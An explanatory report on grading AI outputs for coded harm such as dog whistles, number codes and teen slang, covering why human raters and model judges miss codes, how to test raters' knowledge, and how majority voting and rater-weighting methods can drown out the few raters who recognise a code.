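# Grading AI outputs for coded harm when the graders do not know the codes

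## What coded harm is and how an output gets its grade

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to measure how often their models produce harmful text and train them to produce less of it. Both tasks require grading samples of the output. Raters, people who score or compare outputs, do part of this work, and model judges, AI models or classifiers that score outputs automatically, do much of the rest. This report calls both "graders". Graders can only mark harm they detect, and some harmful text relies on words, numbers or symbols that look ordinary to most readers.

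In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot to finish a note to a "European heritage" hiking group with a sign-off the members will recognise. The model writes, "Good walk on Saturday. Same car park next month, bring boots. 88." One grader writes, "Friendly club message, harmless. 88 is probably the route number." Another writes, "88 is neo-Nazi code for 'Heil Hitler', and the user asked for a sign-off this group would recognise. Harmful."

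The second grader knows a code that anyone can look up. H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, so 88 stands for HH, or "Heil Hitler". *88*, an entry in the Anti-Defamation League's hate symbols database, notes that white supremacists sometimes use the number as a greeting or sign-off. The League is an American organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism. Bellingcat, the investigative journalism group, gives the same reading in its glossary. Both organisations warn readers to judge the number in context. Several well-known NASCAR drivers have raced under 88, and ham radio operators use it to mean "hugs and kisses", so the first grader would have been right if the note had gone to a radio club.

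A coded expression is a word, number, symbol or phrase that has an ordinary meaning for most readers and a second, hidden meaning for some. People who know the hidden meaning are the in-group for that expression, even if they disapprove of it, and everyone else is the out-group. Coded harm is harm that an output does through the hidden meaning. Readers can recognize explicit harm, such as a slur or an open threat, without knowing a code.

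### How the second meaning attaches

Codes differ in how a reader gets from the surface to the hidden meaning, and this decides what a grader would have to know.

The code 88 substitutes numbers for letters. The ADL's *Hate on Display Hate Symbols Database* lists others of this kind, such as 83 for "Heil Christ" and 737, which on a telephone keypad gives the initials of another name for a Californian white supremacist gang. A reader who suspects a code can work out the letters, but still has to know what they stand for. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) separate these two steps. They call codes that a reader can reverse by rule "formal encoding systems", and use "conventional sign reassignment" for existing signs that have acquired a new meaning, which a reader has to learn. The two can occur together, and about 15% of the coded expressions in their 2,000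 posts from TikTok and Bluesky combined more than one mechanism.

Stereotype-based names rely on an old prejudice. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means worldly to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. The paper also includes a glossary of 340 coded expressions. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) similarly traces "dual citizens" to the centuries-old accusation that Jews are disloyal to the countries they live in. Someone who knows the stereotype has a fair chance of guessing the target.

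In-group slang gives an outsider fewer clues. "Soy" is a bean product, but *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) also records it as an insult for liberal or establishment Republican men whom the speaker considers effeminate. Symbols and emoji can be just as hard to interpret, as with the triple parentheses that antisemites use, or fairly easy. In *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, dealt with two posts that used a monkey emoji to refer to Black people.

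People need a shared history or culture to understand some coded phrases. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in the American people. Many evangelical Christians recognized the language of their own worship in what most listeners took for a pleasant platitude. The example also shows that coded language need not be hateful. Firoozfar and colleagues note that the way an expression hides its meaning does not show harmful intent, and that vulnerable people use codes to protect themselves.

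### Dog whistles, deniability and change

A dog whistle is a coded expression used so that an in-group hears a second meaning that the speaker can deny. In *Dogwhistles* (2024), the philosopher Jennifer Saul uses "overt code" dogwhistle for the kind that sends a clear message to people who know the code. The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready have the most developed account of how dog whistles work. Their *Signaling Without Saying* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of dog whistle meaning, which McCready's *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (2020) sets out with examples from American politics.

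An identifying dog whistle only signals who the speaker is. Bush's phrase marks him as an evangelical but adds nothing to his claim about the power in question. An enriching dog whistle also changes what the speaker says. When the congressman Paul Ryan spoke in 2014 of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities", everyone heard a claim about a place, which some also took to be about African American neighbourhoods.

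The model behind this is a signalling game in which the listener reasons by Bayes' rule:

P(persona | message) ∝ P(persona) × P(message | persona)

A persona here is a social identity, such as "evangelical" or "opponent of vaccines". Listeners differ in their beliefs about how strongly a phrase goes with a persona. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two listeners each give a 10% chance that a politician opposes vaccines, and the politician then says "big pharma". The first listener thinks that opponents of vaccines use the phrase half the time and other people use it 5% of the time, so this listener's estimate rises to about 53%. The second thinks everybody uses it equally often, and stays at 10%. The speaker's payoff is a sum over the whole audience, so a dog whistle benefits the speaker when the listeners who catch it approve and those who would object miss it. The inference can also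 be wrong. The Green politician Jill Stein drew accusations of opposing vaccines for using this phrase, after saying that she thought vaccines work.

The two kinds of dog whistle cause different problems for graders. An enriching dog whistle has a decoded meaning, which is a plain statement of its second meaning, and a grader can assess that like any other claim. The 88 in the hiking note adds no claim. It changes only what the note signals about its writer, so a grader looking for harmful statements may find none even after learning the code.

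Graders cannot settle such cases by looking up the meaning, because coded meanings are deniable. McCready compares dog whistles with slurs. A speaker who calls a German a "kraut" cannot coherently add that they have nothing against Germans, whereas a speaker who says that someone is "on welfare" can coherently deny any hostility. The coded meaning is therefore not part of what the words conventionally mean. It still depends on the exact wording, because "downtown neighbourhoods" does not carry the coded meaning of "inner city". A grader who paraphrases an output to judge its content can therefore miss the harm.

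Codes can also stop working once they are widely recognised. In 1988 an outside group supporting George H. W. Bush for president ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed violent crimes while on furlough from prison. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress using Horton's name that year were very conservative, but that more liberal members soon took it up and it no longer worked as a dog whistle. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle in which users weigh a code's expected benefit against deniability. Because codes change in this way, Sasse and colleagues argue that hand-made lists cannot keep up. Some codes remain common after exposure, however. Reference works explain 88 in full, and the ADL still counts it among the most common white supremacist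 symbols.

### From an output to a score

A grader reads an output and a set of instructions, then gives the output a mark. Someone combines the marks of several graders into one label. The labels are then used either to calculate a score in a safety evaluation, such as the share of outputs that were harmful, or to provide a training signal that changes the model.

A grader's instructions can be very short. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the model judge for six safety benchmarks gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the response complies with a harmful request. The request for a hiking note does not look harmful, so a judge may never consider the 88. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) uses a broader prompt, which has a 1-to-5 scale and a list of harms beginning with negative stereotypes and discrimination.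 The list does not mention hidden meanings, but a judge that knew the code would have grounds to mark the note down.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses a majority vote among several model judges to decide whether a response is harmful. To validate this, the researchers sampled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language and compared the majority label with human annotations. The two agreed about 94% of the time. This is good evidence for harms that the annotators could see, but when people and models miss the same code, their shared mistake counts as agreement and raises the figure. The judges are also instructed to treat incoherent or nonsensical answers as safe. That is sensible for garbled text but awkward for coded harm, since a code such as a stray number at the end of a note can look like nonsense.

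The best-known use of grades in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare outputs, a reward model fitted to their preferences scores new outputs in their place, and the language model is trained to get higher scores. If the raters saw nothing wrong with notes like the one to the hiking group, their preferences provide no signal against writing such notes.

Two numbers describe how well a grader does. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the grader passes. Here are invented results for 100 outputs:

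| Kind of output | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit harm | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Coded harm | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Harmless | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The grader flags 14 of the 20 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 70%, and passes 76 of the 80 harmless ones, a specificity of 95%. The overall sensitivity doesn't show that the grader flags all of the explicitly harmful outputs but only 25% of the coded ones.

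Graders can easily raise sensitivity at the expense of specificity. A grader who flags every 88 will catch the hiking note but also wrongly flag the radio operators and the racing fans. Mendelsohn and colleagues caution that the innocent meaning may be more common for many entries in their glossary. The Oversight Board saw this with the monkey emoji. Most of the public posts with the most engagement that used it on Facebook and Instagram were videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks. Even in discussions of Black people, some users were commenting on racism they had experienced.

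### Why a grader misses coded harm

Suppose that three graders all pass the hiking note.

The first grader has never seen 88 used as a code and takes it for a route number. When asked what else it might mean, this grader has no answer. More careful reading will not help because the grader lacks the necessary knowledge. The solution is to provide the decoded meaning with the output or use a grader who already knows it.

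The second is a model judge. It passes the note, but when asked separately what 88 means to white supremacists, it explains the code correctly. This is an application gap. The judge has the fact but didn't use it, so the fix has to prompt it to do so, for instance by telling it to check for second meanings before it grades. A result from Firoozfar and colleagues suggests this can help. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, to find coded language in posts. It caught 59% of the posts with rule-based codes, and 95% when the prompt also described encoding mechanisms, so the model probably already had most of the needed ability. The gain was smaller, from 56% to 71%, for reassigned signs, whose meanings a reader has to have learned. The rule-based group had only 63 posts, and the task was to spot coding rather than to judge harm.

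The third grader recognises the code and types "Nazi sign-off?" in the comment box. But the grader has been told to judge whether the response assists with a harmful request, and arranging a walk is not one, so the grader answers no. This is a rule gap, meaning that the rules, as the grader reads them, do not count implicit harm. The instructions have to be rewritten, because a glossary would not help a grader who already recognises the code.

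Rule gaps can be large in practice. The Oversight Board examined a Croatian Facebook page's post of an edited "Pied Piper" cartoon, in which a piper drives rats out of the city of Knin. The video never names ethnic Serbs, but it alludes to a 1995 Croatian military operation that displaced Serb civilians, and the comments showed that viewers understood the reference. About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators found no violation. The Board inferred from their verdicts that they read the policy as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. The inference could be wrong for some of them, but it is hard to believe that so many Croatian speakers all missed the reference.

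Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon* that its reviewers read the policy narrowly, applying its letter, so that decisions stay consistent at high volume. Its example was a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally captioned "wow", which might express praise or horror. Meta agreed to clarify its rules, but only to say that it removes implicit hate speech if someone escalates the post and the intent is reasonably clear. This protects specificity, but it means first-line reviewers pass much of the coded harm they see.

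One decision can involve all of these failures. In the Oversight Board's emoji cases, a routing fault sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Reviewers also misapplied Meta's guidance on what a monkey emoji can mean, and the company's classifiers prioritised explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. Meta says it has since fixed the routing, but that will not change what the classifiers detect.

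## Testing whether human raters know the codes

A rater may mark an output as harmless because it is harmless or because the rater missed a code. Researchers can tell which by giving the same outputs to people who know the codes, or by asking the raters which codes they know.

### Domain experts and trained students in Chicago

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had four people label 1,851 tweets with images, hoping to train software that detects early signs of violence. The tweets came from 173 users found through the online contacts of a young gang member in Chicago. Each of the four labelled every tweet for aggression, loss (mostly grief) and substance use.

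Two of the four were domain experts, people who know a community's codes from living in it, working with it or studying it. One was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who did outreach for a violence prevention organisation there. The researchers gave them no definitions of the three labels, because they wanted to learn from the experts what counts as aggression.

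The other two were graduate students in social work. They learned about local geography and gang rivalries from material that drew on the experts' knowledge. They then spent a week observing the accounts of 20 users and labelled 100 practice posts, and an experienced annotator checked their labels for mistakes. Few people who grade chatbot outputs are likely to get this much training on a single community.

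The two groups mostly agreed about loss and substance use, but not about aggression. The two students marked 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets as aggressive, while the two experts marked 13.4% and 20.3%. If a tweet counts as aggressive for a group when either member marked it, the groups disagreed on 19% of tweets. In about 95% of those disagreements, only the experts had marked the tweet as aggressive.

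These percentages allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. At least one expert marked about 436 tweets as aggressive, and at least one student marked about 104 of the same tweets. If the experts were always right, the students' combined sensitivity was about 24% and specificity was close to 99%.

In interviews, however, the experts admitted to mislabeling some tweets by accident, possibly because they worked fast. They also often disagreed with each other. Of the roughly 436 tweets that either expert marked, both marked only about 188. Patton and colleagues doubt that every tweet has a single correct label, so 24% is best read as a measure of how much the groups differed.

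Simple agreement would have been a poor way to identify the better raters. The students agreed on the aggression label for 94% of the tweets, and the experts for 87%. But the students agreed more because they rarely marked any tweet as aggressive. Both students marked the same tweet as aggressive in only about 1% of cases, and the correlation between their aggression labels was 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the experts.

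Hand gestures account for much of the gap between the groups. The groups disagreed about aggression in 42% of the 572 images that showed a gesture, and these cases made up roughly two thirds of all their disagreements over aggression. The experts told an interviewer that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation with the gang, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect for it, meanings that an outsider would not recognize.

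For the students, a gesture in the image did not measurably raise the chance that either would mark the tweet as aggressive or that the two would disagree. They disagreed over handguns, which anyone can recognize. A researcher who had only the students' labels and looked into their disagreements would have studied guns and had no reason to look at gestures. Patton and colleagues add that hiring more non-experts would probably not have helped.

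### Knowledge or stakes?

Patton and colleagues also offer an explanation unrelated to knowledge. The experts may have marked anything doubtful as a threat because someone they know could die if they miss one, whereas a student who misses one has made only a minor mistake. The students may also have held back for fear of reinforcing stereotypes about young Black people.

The handgun images support this. The groups disagreed about aggression in 44% of them, nearly always because the experts marked the tweet as aggressive and the students didn't. The students could see the guns, so they must have applied a stricter standard for calling a tweet aggressive.

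Reluctance is a poor explanation for the gesture results, however. If the students had understood the gestures but been reluctant to mark them, I would expect the gestures to have had at least some effect on their labels, as guns did.

 

The students also made errors in the other direction. The students and experts disagreed about substance use in a quarter of the 185 images that showed a joint, and in about 95% of those cases only the students marked it. The students also had trouble with "asl", which in these tweets was a phonetic spelling of "as hell". This pattern does not fit a general reluctance to stereotype. The students seem to have relied on what an outsider can see, so they gave too much weight to visible joints and missed the meaning of gestures. Telling such raters to be stricter would probably produce more false alarms about joints without teaching them what the gestures mean.

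Patton and colleagues then tested whether a simple statistical model could predict which tweets the students and experts would disagree on. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted disagreements that were real with the share of real disagreements that the model found. A perfect model scores 1. After training on only 50 tweets, the model scored about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for random guessing at the true rate of disagreement. It used nine features that people had tagged in the images, such as guns, gestures, joints and money. Adding the 500 most common words and emojis made its predictions worse, because the model then learned from chance patterns in the training tweets.

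A grading project could use this to save its experts' time. Experts and ordinary raters would both label a small batch, and the model would then select which of the remaining items an expert should see. This depends on someone thinking to tag features such as hand gestures. The experts also recognised a handmade card of a kind that people send from prison, and drawings of local rappers who had been killed. Neither was among the nine features, and such things are too rare for a model to learn from a few examples.

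### Slang that adults half know

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, tested more people and asked them directly about 100 expressions used by children born since 2010. Mehta was at a middle school in California at the time. The participants were 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents or caregivers, and 12 professional moderators with experience of platforms for young people.

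The researchers scored each group on the basic meaning of the expressions, on how the meaning changes with context, and on whether people recognised potential harm:

| Group | Basic meaning | Context | Potential harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Young people (24) | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents (18) | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators (12) | 72% | 45% | 38% |

Both groups of adults knew the basic meaning of about 70% of the expressions but recognised potential harm in fewer than 40%. The phrase "Let him cook" shows why these figures differ so much. Players use it to tell others to let a skilled player get on with it, but they also use it to mock someone who is about to fail. An adult could know the first use but not the second. Raters who sincerely say they know a phrase may therefore know only its harmless use.

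The moderators did especially badly on abbreviations whose meaning had changed, identifying the current use only 28% of the time. One example was "kys", which the paper traces to a wellness phrase of the 2000s and which now means "kill yourself".

The groups are so small that minor differences between them mean little. The paper gives no margins of error for the human scores, but if individual moderators' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around the group's 38% would be roughly 28% to 48%. Chance could then easily explain the moderators' three-point lead over the parents, but not the 54-point gap between moderators and young people.

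But that gap has two bigger problems than sample size. Young people helped establish what the expressions meant, and their interpretations served as the standard, so their near-perfect scores partly measure agreement with their own age group. The tasks also differed, because the young people explained expressions in their own words, with screenshots for context, while the adults filled in an online questionnaire. The study is good evidence that these adults missed a lot and that professional experience was not much help, but it is weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap.

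### Asking the public

Neither study shows how many ordinary people would recognise a particular code. *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish survey by Elina Lindgren and colleagues that is better designed to measure this. The survey team invited 1,780 Swedes, selected to vary in age, gender and education, and 900 of them completed the task. Participants read sentences containing one of twelve possible dog whistles from the Swedish media, and replaced the expression with other words that kept the meaning of the sentence.

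*Återvandring*, or "re-migration", was one of the twelve. Its literal meaning is that people return voluntarily to the country they came from, but its hidden meaning is deportation. Someone who replaces it with "deportation" shows that they read the hidden meaning without being prompted. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into hidden meaning, literal meaning, and neither. The share of people in the hidden-meaning group is the recognition rate for that expression in that sentence.

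Asking people what a word means in a particular sentence can understate what they know, since someone who knows the hidden meaning may decide that the sentence is innocent. The answers can also be hard to sort into hidden and ordinary meanings. In Swedish, *globalist* has several hidden meanings, including Jews, opponents of nationalism and a wealthy elite. *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT* (Hertzberg, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) used survey answers to study a language model's numerical representations of text. It found that when the answers were harder for people to sort, the model's representations also separated the two meanings less well.

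Whether raters recognize a code probably depends a lot on what they read. Boholm and colleagues found *globalist* about 48 times per million words on Flashback, a Swedish forum with a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, and 2.5 times on Familjeliv, a forum about family life. Two raters with the same education and native language could therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to have seen the code, so recruiting "native Swedish speakers" does not ensure that raters know it.

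### Raters who understand and still pass

Some raters know what a post means and pass it anyway. The Croatian moderators who passed the Pied Piper cartoon about the city of Knin are probably an example. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon (2022-001-FB-UA)* (2022), users reported the video 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech, but none of the Croatian-speaking reviewers sent it to a specialist team. The rats in the video leave on a tractor, as some Serbs did when they fled in 1995, and the piper comes from a village that features in a well-known anti-Serb song.

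The Oversight Board attributed the reviewers' verdicts to a narrow reading of the rules, and Meta's later handling of the video supports this explanation. In January 2022, Meta's policy team decided to remove the video for violating the "spirit" of the hate speech policy, so the team must have understood the reference. But it still held that the video did not violate the letter of the policy, because it assumed the wording did not cover groups that a post identifies only implicitly. Meta later changed its mind about that too. People who knew the code had therefore read the rule the same way the reviewers are thought to have read it. This is a rule gap, which a vocabulary test would not have found.

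The early decisions also made later ones harder to correct. After human reviewers had passed the video a certain number of times, an automatic system began rejecting new reports without another review. One user whose report it rejected brought the appeal that reached the Board.

Nobody seems to have asked the reviewers what they thought the rats stood for, so some may have understood the reference and not minded it.

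### Ignorance and attitude

That possibility is real in other settings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English, and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

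The anti-Black posts needed little or no decoding. One read, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference." Even so, people who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). The raters' race mattered much less. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

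A second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, found the same link between racist beliefs and lower ratings for anti-Black posts. It was closer to ordinary grading work, because each post got only six ratings. Across the two studies, raters who scored high on the scale were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Such raters could pass a racist output and flag a harmless one, and giving them a glossary would not correct either mistake.

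Sap and colleagues asked raters for personal opinions and did not define toxic language, so the raters' attitudes could easily affect their ratings. Detailed rules might reduce this effect. But the results mean that a low toxicity rating for a coded post is ambiguous, because the rater may not know the code, or may know it and see nothing wrong with the message. To find out which, someone has to ask raters what they think the post means, separately from how bad they think it is.

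### A knowledge test for raters

OpenAI ran a related test when it hired raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that they labelled a set of prompts and outputs as sensitive or not, counting material such as toxic, sexual, violent and political content as sensitive. Candidates labelled the same set, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about, because they wanted the team as a whole to cover a broad range.

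This is a useful precedent, but it would not reliably detect raters who do not know the codes. The researchers wrote the answer key, so candidates could not lose marks for missing a code that the researchers did not know either. An overall agreement score can also hide a complete failure on coded items. If 8 out of 100 items contain coded harm, a candidate who misses all 8 and gets everything else right still scores 92%. Candidates are also unlikely to report the gap themselves, because someone who has only seen 88 used as a number has no reason to mention it.

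A better test would start with codes from public reference works, chosen to suit the communities and languages of the model's users. People who know those communities should check the answer key. Each code would appear in two short outputs, one using its hidden meaning and the other its ordinary meaning. For 88, these could be the hiking group's note and a friendly message between radio operators. A rater who flags both is suspicious of the number but can't tell the two uses apart.

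Real innocent uses are easy to find. Boholm and Sayeed (2023), in *Political dogwhistles and community divergence in semantic change*, give examples for the Swedish verb *berika* ("enrich"), which anti-immigrant writers use ironically for crime by immigrants. On the forum Familjeliv, someone wrote that their partner's origins enriched them enormously. On Flashback, one writer used the word for an immigrant doing something to "a native", while another used it innocently, about a political movement whose members enriched themselves at others' expense. Taking coded and innocent examples from the same forum is a good idea, because raters could otherwise tell them apart by general tone.

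The order of the questions matters. Raters should first grade all the outputs under their normal instructions, mixed in with ordinary work and without any warning about codes. Only then should the tester ask what each expression means in its output and whether it could mean something else to some readers. Asking earlier would give the game away. Finally, the tester supplies the decoded meaning, asks for a new grade, and asks the rater to explain it. For an output that contains coded harm and that the rater first passed, the answers point to different causes:

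| Rater's own explanation of the code | Grade after learning the decoded meaning | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, or only the ordinary meaning | Harmful | Knowledge gap |
| Correct | Harmful | Application gap |
| Correct | Harmless, because "the rules don't cover this" | Rule gap |
| Correct | Harmless, because "there's nothing wrong with it" | Attitude |

The table is simplified, since a rater can have more than one of these problems. A rater who learns what 88 means might still pass the hiking note because the rules only cover assistance with harmful requests. A correct explanation followed by a changed grade is not conclusive either, because the rater may have realised what the tester wanted.

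Raters should explain the codes in their own words, as the Swedish participants and the young people in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study did. Multiple-choice questions are quicker to mark, but they give hints and reward guessing. With four options, a rater who knows 40% of the codes and guesses the rest will score about 55% on average. At least two people should mark the free answers independently, and the test report should state how often they agreed.

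The project should break down the results by type of code. Suppose a team of raters can explain 90% of the number codes and 30% of the teenage slang. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average is 60%, which is far from the score for either type. From the separate scores, the project can see that its grades for number codes are fairly trustworthy and that it needs help with slang. For each type, the project should report the share of coded uses that raters flagged and the share of innocent uses that they passed.

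Breaking scores down by type of code requires a fair number of test items. If a rater correctly explains 7 out of 10 slang terms, the 95% confidence interval for their score runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100, it runs from about 60% to 78%. Few raters will answer 100 questions on every type of code, so a short test is better for describing a whole team than for ranking the people in it.

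Taking the test also teaches raters the codes, so their later grades will no longer represent the team's. To find out how good its existing grades are, a project should therefore test a random sample of its raters and apply the result to the rest. It will also have to repeat the test with new codes. For *berika* and *återvandring*, Boholm and colleagues found that changes in how strongly Flashback users associated each word with its hidden meaning helped to predict similar changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later. Changes on Familjeliv did not predict those on Flashback, and *globalist* showed no clear pattern in either direction. This evidence covers only two words in one country, but it suggests that a test built only from mainstream sources could be several months out of date.

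## Combining ratings when only a few raters know the code

Suppose a project tests its raters and finds that one in ten knows what 88 means to neo-Nazis. Five raters picked at random then grade the note to the hiking group, and the majority decides. Assume for simplicity that raters who know the code always flag the note and the others never do.

If 10% of raters know the code, the chance that none of the five knows it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of panels include at least one rater who does. But a majority takes three flags, and only 0.9% of panels include at least three raters who know the code. If 30% of raters know it, 83% of panels include at least one of them, but only 16% of panels flag the note. In both cases the project would catch more with a single rater than with a majority vote of five.

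Hiring more raters makes the result worse whenever fewer than half of them know the code. The table shows how often a majority flags the note:

| Share of raters who know the code | 1 rater | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 75% | 85% |

The bottom row illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. The other two rows show the reverse. Fewer than half of raters know the code, so a larger panel's majority is more likely to miss it. As a panel grows, the share of its members who flag the note tends to get closer to the share of all raters who know the code. A panel of five can include three informed members by luck, but a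 panel of 25 will rarely include 13.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a similar effect in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* when they asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to guess the prices of modern artworks. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing the price above $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. Raters likewise all know that most numbers have no coded meaning, so a majority vote can overcount that knowledge too.

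Majority voting works well when most raters are competent. Li (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, found that with five or more labels per item and mostly good workers, it beat most of the statistical methods meant to replace it. Most raters are competent at grading slurs and open threats, but the same raters can be hopeless at number codes. Collecting more outputs won't average out their errors, because a rater who doesn't know 88 will miss it every time. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority voting treats a rater's judgements of different items as independent, when they are often correlated.

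### Flagging on a single vote

The obvious remedy is to flag an output if any rater flags it. The more often individual raters flag harmless outputs, the more false alarms this rule produces. If five raters each flag 2% of harmless outputs, independently of one another, the panel wrongly flags 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of them.

| Flags needed, out of five | Coded output flagged if 10% know the code | Coded output flagged if 30% know it | Harmless output flagged |
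|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 41% | 83% | 9.6% |
| Two | 8% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Three | 0.9% | 16% | under 0.01% |

Coded harm is probably rare in most samples, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain coded harm, the other 980 are harmless, and 10% of raters know the codes. The one-flag rule catches about 8 of the 20 coded outputs and wrongly flags about 94 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve flagged outputs contains coded harm. With ten raters per output, the rule would catch 65% of the coded outputs but wrongly flag 18% of the harmless ones.

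Requiring two flags is a decent compromise if 30% of raters know the code, but a poor one if only 10% do. It would also produce more false alarms in practice than the table suggests, because raters' false alarms tend to fall on the same outputs. For example, two suspicious raters may well both flag a radio operator's friendly use of 88.

With automatic classifiers, a rule that flags a comment whenever at least one classifier does can flag a large share of the data. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments about American news videos. About 17.5% of the comments were flagged by exactly one classifier, 0.03% by all nine, and nearly half by none, so the one-flag rule would have flagged more than half. The researchers had no correct labels for the full set, so nobody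 knows how many of the lone flags were right.

### High agreement from shared ignorance

Projects often judge the quality of their labels by how well raters agree. Simple percentages can mislead, as with the Chicago students, who agreed largely because they flagged so little. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and scales. All three compare raters only with each other, so they can't detect a mistake the raters share.

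Suppose that of 100 outputs, 12 contain explicit harm, 8 contain coded harm and 80 are harmless. Two raters who know no codes both flag only the 12 explicit ones. Their kappa is 1, the maximum, though they have missed 40% of the harmful outputs. One of them then learns the codes and correctly flags all 20. The two now agree on 92 outputs, against about 73 expected by chance, so kappa falls to 0.71 and Krippendorff's alpha to about 0.70. A manager who watches only these statistics will conclude that something has gone wrong, even though one rater has improved.

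Shared ignorance of the codes also limits what published agreement figures can show. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) reports average kappas between pairs of raters of 0.50 to 0.78 across three hate speech datasets, each with three human raters per post. In the Spanish dataset, all three raters agreed on 87% of posts. These figures can't show how many of the posts unanimously labelled "no hate" contain codes that all three raters missed.

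Piot and colleagues also use cross-rater reliability, which measures how well one group of raters reproduces another group's labels. This would be more useful for coded harm if one of the groups knows the codes.

### How weighting can silence the informed rater

If some raters are better than others, it seems sensible to give the better ones more weight. The best-known way to do this without an answer key is the method the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates the correct labels and the raters' error rates together, using each to estimate the other.

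Suppose that five raters grade the same 100 outputs. All five flag 95% of the explicit harm and 2% of harmless outputs. Four don't know the codes and treat the 8 coded outputs as harmless, while the fifth flags all 8. The method then goes as follows:

1. It starts from a provisional label for each output, usually the majority's. The 12 explicit outputs come out as harmful and the other 88, including the coded ones, as harmless.
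2. It compares each rater with these labels. The four uninformed raters appear to have a specificity of 98%. The informed rater's 8 correct flags count as false alarms, so that rater's specificity appears to be only 89%.
3. It recalculates the chance that each output is harmful, using the estimated error rates. A flag from an uninformed rater multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95/0.02, or about 48. A flag from the informed rater multiplies them by only 0.95/0.11, or about 9.
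4. It repeats the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

For a coded output, the informed rater's flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 9, but each of the other four raters' passes divides them by about 20, so the estimated chance of harm is about 1 in 125,000. The labels and weights do not change. Even if two of the five raters were informed and both flagged the output, the estimate would be only about 0.1%.

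The method goes wrong because it assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. It therefore treats four passes as four separate pieces of evidence, even though all four have the same cause. If most raters know the code, the method works as intended and gives less weight to those who don't.

Knowing each rater's true accuracy would not solve this either. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that for yes-or-no questions and independent errors, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability x is log(x / (1 − x)). They wrote about combining AI models, but the formula applies to people too. Suppose the informed rater is right about 98% of all outputs and each of the four uninformed raters is right about 92%, because most outputs contain no code. The informed rater gets a weight of 3.9 and the other four get a total of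 9.8, so the informed rater still loses every vote about a code. A single accuracy score per rater is too coarse, so the weights would have to differ by type of code, which requires something like the separate test scores described in the previous section.

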